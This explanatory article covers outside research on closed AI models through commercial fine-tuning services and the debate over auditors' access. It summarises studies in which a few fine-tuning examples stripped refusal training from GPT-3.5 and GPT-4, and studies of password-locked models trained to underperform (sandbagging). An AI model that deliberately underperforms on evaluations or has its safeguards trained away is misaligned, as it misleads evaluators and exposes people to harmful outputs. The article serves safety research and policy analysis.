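# Independent security research on closed AI models through cloud fine-tuning services

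## What a fine-tuning service lets an outside researcher do

A fine-tuning API is a cloud service that trains a private version of an AI company's model on a customer's data without giving the customer the model itself. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all sold one, mainly to businesses that want a model to sort documents, follow a fixed format or answer in a house style. Since 2023, outside researchers have bought these services to study how commercial models fail.

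A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run, inspect or further train them. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a cloud company's. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

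A researcher with a copy of Llama can retrain it without anyone's permission and repeat the experiment in five years. With a closed model, the seller decides which versions customers may train, on what data, at what price and until when. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, now opens with a notice that the company is winding the service down and has closed it to new users. Models that customers have already trained will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Google still sells fine-tuning, but not for every model it releases. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record full availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, but that month's launch entries for the newer Gemini 4 models list no tuning. External evaluators avoid part of this dependence by testing models on terms they agree with the developer, while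 an independent researcher gets the same access as any other customer.

### One job, from upload to answer

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and each run is called a fine-tuning job. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to write terse product descriptions also changes how it answers medical questions. The researcher first prepares a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 pairs. OpenAI accepts as few as ten and suggests starting with fifty.

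The provider may then screen the file. The clearest public account of this screening is Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. An automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a severity threshold, which customers cannot change, the job fails before training starts and Microsoft charges nothing. The sample error message lists the harmful categories found but not the examples that triggered the failure. Google Cloud's instructions for Gemini don't mention such a check.

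Training proceeds by small corrections. In the standard form of supervised fine-tuning, the service looks at the probability the model gave to each token of the wanted answer and turns these into one number, the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted answer, and T is the answer's length in tokens. The loss falls as the model gives the wanted answer more probability. The service computes the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to move each trainable weight to lower the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in that direction.

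Google Cloud lets the customer adjust this process through a few settings. The number of epochs is the number of complete passes through the file, so three epochs over 500 pairs means 1,500 training examples, counting repeats. The learning-rate multiplier makes each correction larger or smaller than Google's recommended size. Its default is 1, but the instructions do not give the recommended rate, so a researcher who wants to repeat the run on an open-weight model has to guess it.

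The remaining setting is the size of the adapter, a small set of new weights that the service trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. A common design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft uses for the OpenAI models on Azure. Where the original model has a grid of weights W, with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses W + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers; with r at 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Google Cloud has allowed adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also 16 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those values suggest that adapter size is r, in which case customers train far fewer weights than the original model contains.

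Training a small adapter is cheap and enough for most commercial purposes, but it makes negative research results hard to interpret, because a behaviour that survives it might not survive more thorough training. Google Cloud offers full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, for open models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), so customers who choose one of those models can check.

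While a Gemini job runs, the customer can watch the loss and the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, on the training file and on a separate validation file if there is one. When the job ends, Google returns a name for the tuned model and an endpoint, the address to which the customer sends prompts. OpenAI returns much the same, plus saved copies of the model from the last three epochs (passes over the training file). A sample record in OpenAI's guide shows ten epochs on a tiny file taking about fifteen minutes.

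At Microsoft and OpenAI, the tuned model must pass a second check before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda and instructions for illegal acts, each with its own pass mark. If the model passes, the customer can pay to use it like any other model. The researcher can then send the same medical questions to the tuned model and the underlying one and compare the answers.

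### What the provider keeps

The researcher never receives the weights, including those of the adapter trained on the researcher's own data. The service also withholds the gradients and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. So the researcher can observe that the medical answers changed, but cannot examine the model's internals to find out why.

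Customers also have little control over the loss function, since in a supervised job they choose the examples but the provider chooses the formula. Google's reinforcement tuning gives them more control by letting them define what counts as a good answer. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score well on up to 16 reward functions, which customers can write in Python, according to Google Cloud. But the code receives only the answer, so it cannot express a goal about the model's internals, such as keeping certain activations unchanged.

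Supervised fine-tuning trains a reasoning model to skip its intermediate reasoning, because the example pairs contain none. Google Cloud advises customers to turn reasoning off or down on the tuned task. The model a researcher studies then differs in an important way from the one the public uses, because it reasons less or not at all.

Customers also cannot tune the pretrained-only version of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and customers can tune only the finished product. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of memorised books, tested both versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The pretrained version reproduced a great deal of book text, the finished version reproduced almost none, and further training brought most of it back. This is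 good evidence that the developer's training after pretraining had hidden the text without removing it. For GPT-4o, the study could not measure how much text the pretrained version reproduced.

The provider's filters also stay in place. Liu and colleagues report that output filters lowered some of their scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an outside researcher cannot turn the filters off to measure how much.

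### Three depths of access

People who study AI audits describe access in terms borrowed from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output token.

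Researchers disagree about which level of model access includes fine-tuning. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor can fine-tune only with white-box access or with what they call de facto white-box access, which allows any procedure on the model through an interface but no copying of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list "unfiltered fine-tuning" on custom data as a grey-box method and reserve the white-box level for fine-tuning with a custom loss function. The later scheme suits commercial services better because it separates choosing the data from choosing the loss function, and customers can mostly choose only the data.

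Even by that scheme, ordinary customer fine-tuning falls short of the grey-box level wherever the provider screens both the training data and the trained model. Data screening can reject the examples needed to test for dangerous abilities, and the check after training can withhold the model. For example, a researcher testing whether some harmless-looking data makes a model more violent could be denied the model because it did become more violent. The researcher would then know only which category the model failed, and couldn't examine the model itself.

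Charnock and colleagues also have in mind evaluators who work with the developer before release, and who might get a version of the model without refusal training or permission to disable the safety filters. A fine-tuning customer, by contrast, can study only the models on sale, with the filters on and a limit on simultaneous jobs. Casper and colleagues describe many degrees of grey-box access, and the customer's is close to black-box.

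### Four uses in research

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so it cannot show how further training would affect the model's safeguards or other behaviour. When a prompt fails to elicit an ability or a memorised text, a researcher can seldom tell from the output alone whether the model lacks it, the model has learned to withhold it, or a filter removed it.

The most direct use of fine-tuning is to test whether a model's safeguards survive it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals or output filters. If a company lets customers train its model, the effect of that training on refusals is part of how the product behaves. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a case where a model's dormant harmful abilities pose a risk. According to Liu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a very small amount of harmful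 training data could compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test does not understate its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this. One team, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those models. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every weakened model.

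Training was less useful for identifying which models were deliberately underperforming, because it sometimes improved the others too. The second team classified one model of five correctly without training and two of five with it. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. They also had the weights of the model they studied, Llama 3.3 70B. The result supports using training to elicit capabilities, but it does not show that a customer could do as well through a commercial service, with a small adapter and screened data.

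The product-description experiment belongs to a third line of work, on how training in one area changes behaviour in others. Companies often tune models for narrow tasks and usually test them on those tasks, so a side effect elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they then behaved badly in domains unrelated to code.

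Fine-tuning can also help show what data a developer trained its model on. Developers seldom publish this, and authors are suing several of them over copyrighted books. If a tuned model reproduces a long passage that was in neither the customer's file nor the prompt, the passage very probably came from the developer's training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their makers' APIs, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 through another service. They obtained verbatim passages of more than 460 words and, by their own measure, as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books.

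Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the study's percentage because it counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Specialists usually require about 37 words before they rule out coincidence. The study's own breakdown supports this objection: in the larger of its two sets of tests, 77 percent of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words and under 6 percent was in runs of 50 or more. Cooper also found no controls for chance matches. However, a version of the study's paper includes two, which put the chance level well below the results. GPT-4o before the extra training also scored only about 7 percent on the same measure, with no run longer than 26 words. Chance therefore cannot account for the whole effect, though how much of each book the models had memorised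 remains uncertain. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can lead models to reproduce memorised training data.

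## The first tests of closed models after customer fine-tuning, 2023

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 22 August 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). Before then, only customers in a private trial could fine-tune it. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested uses such as making the model always answer in German or match a company's tone, and promised to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 that autumn.

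OpenAI had long treated its API as a safeguard. When it launched its first API in 2020, it wrote that offering a model this way "feels inherently safer" than publishing it, because the company could change the terms of access if harmful uses appeared. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* explained that OpenAI would see who was using the model and could cut them off. By 2023 the company was making a similar case about regulation. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI argued that models like GPT-3.5 were not high risk if the provider ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable precautions.

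The safety testing behind such claims covered models that customers could not change. More than 50 outside experts helped to test GPT-4 before its release, but the safety assessment in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts custom fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope". One of the testers, the Alignment Research Center, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI gave the center early versions of the model but no way to fine-tune them. This was defensible in March 2023, when customers could not fine-tune GPT-4 either, but it left little public evidence about how fine-tuning by customers would affect a model's refusals.

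OpenAI relied on data screening to "preserve the default model's safety features" when customers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. An automatic filter and a second system based on GPT-4 checked each training file for unsafe content. This screening would be enough only if unsafe training data were the main cause of unsafe tuned models.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Six weeks after OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford published evidence that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, along with Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Both developers had trained their models to refuse harmful requests. The team used some data designed to undo that training and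 some ordinary data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples designed to undo it cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with most of the harmful requests in the team's test.

The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers that researchers often use to make models more useful. Llama was also fine-tuned on LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images. Training made one pass through each collection.

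To measure the effect, the team wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5, with the rules, the request and a marking scheme in front of it. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that got a 5, the worst grade. Qi and colleagues reported these rates for the ordinary data:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
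|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised the number of fully harmful answers from 18 to 105 out of 330. The average harmfulness grade rose from 1.29 to 2.47, so the model had not lost all its refusals. But a company that trained it on harmless material would have ended up with a much less cautious model. The team gives the example of a firm that builds a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes the model is still as cautious as the original.

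The "before" figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because each collection came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation. The team kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because every combination of model and data moved in the same direction, and the same categories, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, were consistently affected more than others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered those subjects less well, but they allow that the cause may be the text the models were first trained on.

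The researchers offer two explanations for the general loss of safety. A model may partly forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training that rewards helpful answers may work against training that rewards refusals. The experiments don't establish which is correct, but with Llama, larger corrections and smaller batches of examples generally led to more harmful answers. The team could not run the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. Some of the closed model's decline may therefore have come from settings that OpenAI chose.

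The team partly limited the rise in harmfulness by mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 19.7 percent, compared with 31.8 percent without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 percent, no better than with 250. All of these rates were well above the 5.5 percent measured before training.

The rates measure how often answers broke the rules, and are a poor guide to how much damage a tuned model could have done. The team acknowledges that its grading did not account for differences in the seriousness of harm, so a prohibited campaign message and working malware could both get a 5. The study is good evidence that training on harmless data weakened the refusals of two 2023 models, one of which OpenAI has since retired. The size of the effect is specific to those models and to the training methods of the time.

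### Public access and invited access

The team did not need OpenAI's approval for any of this. A developer could sign up, upload a file and pay $0.008 per thousand training tokens. In the launch announcement's example, three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. Qi and colleagues had a grant of research credits from OpenAI, but a group without one could have afforded many of the same jobs.

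Low prices also made the work easy to check. The team promised to release its code and reported results on both a public set of test requests and its own set, which it withheld because some of the answers were too practical. It also named the exact version of GPT-3.5 Turbo it had used. OpenAI said in November 2023 that this version would stay available until 13 June 2024, which gave other groups about eight months to train the same model on the same data.

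OpenAI could change the service around the model even within those months. The team had told the company its results before publishing them, and accepted that new safeguards might prevent others from reproducing them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same two collections, for $37.95 with Dolly and $17.42 with Alpaca. The results suggested that OpenAI had added safeguards, and the job's log recorded a safety evaluation. But OpenAI did not disclose its training method or everything it did to make the tuned model safer, so the researchers concluded that they could say little about the direct effect of fine-tuning on safety.

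Access to GPT-4 fine-tuning was much harder to get. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), from the University of Illinois and Stanford, used the service before OpenAI offered it to the public. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they reported that training, at an estimated total cost of under $245, led GPT-4 to comply with about 95 percent of their harmful test requests. They describe the work as "a red-teaming effort in collaboration with OpenAI", meaning that they attacked the system to find its weaknesses. They told OpenAI what they had found, and the company added protections before the paper came out. They do not explain how OpenAI chose them or what conditions it set. The collaboration gave them no deeper technical access than GPT-3.5 customers had; they could upload examples and set the number of training passes.

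Customers had a separate route to GPT-4 fine-tuning through an "experimental access program" that OpenAI announced in November 2023. OpenAI said that developers who were actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply. It asked applicants for details of their intended use and promised to notify them when the product was ready for wider use, according to a copy of the application form that a user posted in *Any idea when gpt-4 fine tuning will be released for everyone?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some customers saw a button to request access and others did not. Besides safety, OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the slow start, which was that early results showed GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had.

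Fine-tuning GPT-4 was more expensive, but not prohibitively so. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* lists GPT-4 training at $90 per million tokens, about eleven times the launch price for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the $2.40 job from the 2023 announcement would have cost $27. An independent researcher with no history of fine-tuning still couldn't run that job on GPT-4, and anyone who wanted to check the Illinois result had to get into the programme first. OpenAI made fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, generally available on 20 August 2024.

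These arrangements also affected whose findings reached the public. Qi and colleagues chose their own question and reported their results to OpenAI, whereas OpenAI decided which researchers could fine-tune GPT-4. There is no sign that it held back the Illinois paper, which reached unflattering conclusions, but researchers without access could not produce a paper to compare with it.

### How close to an open-weight model?

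In January 2024 several of the researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 published a policy brief based on their results. Governments were then considering restrictions on the release of open models, partly for safety reasons, and one proposal in the United States would have required developers to get a licence and test their models before release. Henderson and colleagues argued that a closed model which customers can fine-tune is close to an open-weight model in risk, because fine-tuning can cheaply remove the refusals of both, and a test of the original model is little evidence of how customers' versions will behave. They concluded that policymakers should worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it. They also asked providers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

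The brief describes the risks as closer or similar in some places and as "the same" in one. The stronger claim depends on how much a provider can still do after letting a customer train a model.

Screening training data did not stop the deliberate experiments in 2023, and it was badly suited to preventing accidental damage, because a benign dataset such as Alpaca contains nothing for a harmful-text filter to catch. Qi and colleagues add that screening requires the provider to inspect customers' private data. But the provider also controls the training and the finished model, so it can add examples of refusals to every job's training data, as the team did with partial success, and test the result before anyone uses it. Providers later adopted checks on tuned models. Someone who downloads Llama can skip all of these measures. A licence might require them, but the team concedes that such terms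 are difficult to enforce.

The provider can also watch how customers use a tuned model, since the model runs on servers it controls. Monitoring is more likely to stop a fraud operation that needs thousands of messages than a person who wants one dangerous answer, who may have it before anyone looks. Closing an account makes repeated misuse harder but doesn't take back an answer already given. Meta has no comparable way to monitor or stop a person who runs Llama on a private computer.

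Finally, the provider can withdraw the model, which also disables the versions customers have trained from it. Meta cannot recall copies of Llama 2 already downloaded. If researchers discover a serious danger in a model after release, this difference may matter more than any filter.

In 2023 a customer of OpenAI could remove a model's refusals about as cheaply as someone who had downloaded Llama, and a regulator who licensed either model based only on tests of the original would have missed this. That is a good reason to test tuned models, whoever holds the weights, but it does not make the risks the same, because only the closed provider could later detect the misuse, end it for every customer and repair the service. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may prove better suited to future protections. They judged that open and closed models were on "a relatively even playing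 field" at the time, and their evidence supports that for resistance to fine-tuning.

It is harder to establish how much the provider's extra powers reduced the danger in practice. That depends on how often OpenAI caught misuse of tuned models and how quickly it acted, and the 2023 experiments measured neither. Researchers could test whether a fine-tuning job passed the screening, but they had no comparable way to test the monitoring meant to catch whatever got through.

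## What access researchers said they needed, 2023 to 2024

The teams that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 used a product OpenAI had designed for businesses. They could upload examples and choose the number of training passes, and OpenAI decided the rest. Around the same time, other researchers were asking what a service designed for research would offer, and how much access a developer could give to a closed model without releasing the model itself.

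### Structured access

Most of the answers start from structured access, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer designs the interaction to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by altering or copying the system. To prevent harmful use, the developer can vet customers, monitor them and limit their queries. The simplest measure against altering or copying the system is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers.

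Until then, developers who worried about misuse had mostly debated what to publish. Shevlane points out that a model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use, and that withholding some of the information seldom separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried withholding part of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users either had no working chatbot or found substitute code online and had a complete one. A developer that hosts a model can let people use it without letting them copy it, and can change the terms later.

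OpenAI was then planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3, and Shevlane suggested that developers could vet proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds. Outsiders might also study a model's internals without receiving them, by sending the developer an analysis program that the developer would run on the model before returning the results. Alternatively, a developer could give deeper access to trusted researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model.

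Fine-tuning is an awkward case for structured access because it modifies the model, and experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that vetting the training data is not enough to keep the tuned model safe.

Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for structured access, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. This is a reply to critics who might say that structured access leaves too much power with the developer. Shevlane also doubts that giving everyone a copy would share power more widely, because each user would be free to use the technology but would have no say in how others used it.

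### A survey of papers and researchers

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish the minimum access each kind of safety research requires. In April 2023 they collected safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020. They added relevant papers that cited these, for a total of 66, and recorded how the researchers had accessed each model and what they had done with it. Bucknall also interviewed 12 researchers.

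They divide access into five categories, the first of which is sampling. At its simplest, this means sending prompts and collecting answers automatically, but it can also include seeing and adjusting how the service picks each token. A language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The setting τ is called the temperature. When it is near zero, the model almost always outputs the highest-scoring token, and raising it makes less likely tokens appear more often. Researchers who can see the probabilities can calculate the loss on a given text, a standard measure of how well the model predicts it. If they can see only the chosen tokens, they have to estimate the probabilities from many repeated answers.

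The second category, fine-tuning, includes supervised training, training with the researcher's own loss function, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers. Inspection means looking at weights, activations or gradients. Modification means changing the internals while the model runs, for example by setting one component to zero to see what the model can no longer do. The last category, "meta", includes the training data, saved copies from different stages of training, and families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size.

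Researchers can inspect and modify a model without seeing all of its internals. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher could switch off a component without seeing its original values, or train a small classifier on a model's activations without viewing them. This supports Shevlane's suggestion that outsiders could run some tests on a model's internals remotely.

The 66 papers fell into four fields. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their users want, and evaluation researchers measure what models can do and how safely they behave. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work internally, and robustness researchers try to make models cope with unusual or hostile inputs. The table shows how each group accessed the models it studied.

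| Route to the model | Alignment | Evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own organisation's model | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| Open model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| API | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| More than one route | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, yet none relied on an API. This may be because commercial services lacked what alignment researchers needed, but company employees also had little reason to use an API when they could work on their employer's models. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models and five used an API.

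The sample over-represents company research because the search began with company publications. Published papers also omit projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access, so the interviews are better evidence on that point. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly affected which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but had no practical way to train them. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated for that researcher to tune.

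Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a published analysis that attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The author later learned that the developer had not trained the model that way. Fine-tuning studies have a similar weakness when the provider does not disclose its training procedure.

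The access researchers needed depended on their field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sampling, though some also wanted fine-tuning to bring out abilities that prompting didn't reveal. Alignment researchers needed several kinds of fine-tuning, and robustness researchers wanted token probabilities and gradients as well. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". But lack of access to large closed models was not yet holding interpretability back, because its methods were too immature to work on them and most researchers were studying small models.

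Bucknall and Trager also listed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on 10 August 2023. All three offered automated sampling, but only OpenAI gave token probabilities, for at most five candidate tokens at a time, and offered fine-tuning as a standard service. That service allowed only supervised training on the base GPT-3 models. None of the companies let customers supply a loss function, use reinforcement learning, or inspect or modify a model's internals. OpenAI filled one gap 12 days later, before the report appeared in October, by opening fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google has since partly filled another by offering reinforcement tuning.

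Researchers recommended that companies build "research APIs" that offer at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible training for trusted researchers who could show they needed it. They said companies should explain how the fine-tuning works, which need not reveal anything about the underlying model. They also recommended that companies provide token probabilities and model families, and keep old versions available after releasing new ones so that others could repeat the experiments.

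Even this list left out inspecting and modifying a model's internals, which Bucknall and Trager considered too sensitive while the methods were still immature. They proposed confidentiality agreements for some of the more sensitive information, but conceded that such agreements could stop researchers from publishing results that depended on that information. They also did not settle who should count as a trusted researcher. They suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could judge each project, but many outsiders would still depend on an invitation.

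### The argument for access beyond prompts

In January 2024 Casper and colleagues, including Bucknall, argued for the deeper access that the research API omitted. Their paper was about audits, meaning structured evaluations by outsiders, and reported no new experiments. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of their argument than for others.

An auditor can prove that a model has a fault by finding a prompt that exposes it, but cannot prove that no such prompt exists, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Prompting also has practical problems, and Casper and colleagues cite studies for several of them. Results depend on what the auditor thinks to ask, and a model's explanation of its answer often does not match how it reached that answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

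Casper and colleagues then argue that access to a model's internals makes faults easier to find, because an auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Experiments on image-recognition systems support this well. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and they acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective tests. They recommend using both gradient-based search and human-written prompts, since each tends to find failures that the other misses.

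Their case for fine-tuning also rests on experiments, including those by Qi and colleagues, but these mostly measured how fine-tuning weakened models' refusals. In early 2024, the further claim that fine-tuning will reveal a dangerous ability nobody knew the model had rested largely on reasoning. Taylor and colleagues later tested something closer to that claim, using an open-weight model whose abilities they had deliberately hidden.

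Casper and colleagues also hope that a model's internals could help show that a fault is absent. They imagine an auditor checking whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Prompts could only produce examples in which it did or didn't. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics, whatever the prompt. This is a thought experiment, and a classifier might fail because it was too weak to find information that the model was using. Researchers had fully explained only how networks perform simple tasks, and Casper and colleagues describe extending such analysis to large models as an open problem.

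Auditors would also benefit from "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Fine-tuning a model well can take weeks or months of adjusting settings, and having the developer's settings would save an auditor much of that work. In audits of public training data, researchers found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. Inspecting data can therefore be worthwhile, but outsiders cannot say whether a closed developer's data has similar problems.

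The last step is to show that developers could provide all this safely. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that runs an auditor's analyses without letting the auditor copy the weights. In one version, auditors would write their tests on a mock model and the developer would run them on the real one. Auditors who needed full access could work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing. (Legal protection for the researchers themselves is a separate matter.)

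These proposals rest mainly on analogy. Outside financial auditors handle secrets under threat of punishment, but a stolen model might be far more valuable than leaked accounts. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody had yet designed an interface both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. They cite OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fine-tuning service as a process that uses a model's weights without releasing them, which shows that this can be done for one narrow function.

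Developers had little reason to grant more access voluntarily. Every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box, and Casper and colleagues feared that this would become the norm. A weak audit could lead regulators and the public to trust a system without good reason.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as a necessary minimum. Auditors can easily query an AI system many times, and the answers show how it behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, since they also consider queries useful. The choice of access depends on the audit's purpose, and prompts directly test how often the product on sale breaks its rules.

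### What deeper access might cost

Deeper access could expose a developer's trade secrets and help people misuse its models. Bucknall and Trager warn that each new function adds a possible means of attack, and that someone with extensive access to activations could approximate the weights. Even a model's size could be sensitive, because competitors could use it as a target.

Brammer (2023) tried to compare such risks in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The study rates six risks at each of seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Brammer drew on six months of expert interviews, a survey and working-group meetings, and acknowledges relying on the group's judgement where research was lacking. The ratings are informed opinions about risk, not measurements of how often harm occurs.

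Levels 2 and 3 matter most for research services. Level 2 lets users query a model through an API and see only its output. Level 3, "modular API access", also gives them information about the model's components or training. Brammer rates the risk of malicious use as low-medium at level 2 and medium at level 3, because users might learn enough to reverse-engineer parts of the model. The risk that competitors will cut corners on safety rises from low to medium, since they could also learn from the extra information. The malicious-use rating is medium-high for downloadable models and high for fully open ones.

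The case against research access is weaker than it looks from those ratings alone. The risk of reinforcing social bias falls between levels 2 and 3 because researchers can find and report bias more easily. The other three risks stay low, partly because the developer can monitor users and revoke their access. Brammer's working group also concluded that outsiders make most discoveries of unexpected abilities in AI models. However, the ratings cover only risks, so they can't be used to judge whether such discoveries are worth the added danger.

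Fine-tuning services don't fit Brammer's scale. Brammer equates level 3 with the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed, but they wanted users to be able to fine-tune the model, and level 3 prevents this. To show the danger of releasing weights, Brammer cites a team that removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. By then, Qi and colleagues had largely done the same to a closed model for less than $0.20. The malicious-use rating for a fine-tuning service should therefore probably be higher than level 3's, even though the provider can still monitor users and withdraw the model.

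### Harm from too much access and from too little

A year later, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argued that developers and governments could do harm by allowing too much access or too little. Too much could make it easier to defeat a model's safeguards, spread dangerous models that could not be recalled, and leave governments unable to see who was using them. The last two dangers apply mainly to models that people can download, so they are weak reasons to refuse researchers a service that the developer hosts.

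Too little access could prevent valuable uses and concentrate decisions about AI in a few hands. If only the developer could fine-tune a model, for example, speakers of less common languages might not get one that works well in their language. Restrictions could also delay safety research. If today's models pose little danger and later ones pose more, now may be the best time to study how models fail, and researchers who lack access now could not make up the loss later. That argument depends on whether findings from current models will apply to future ones.

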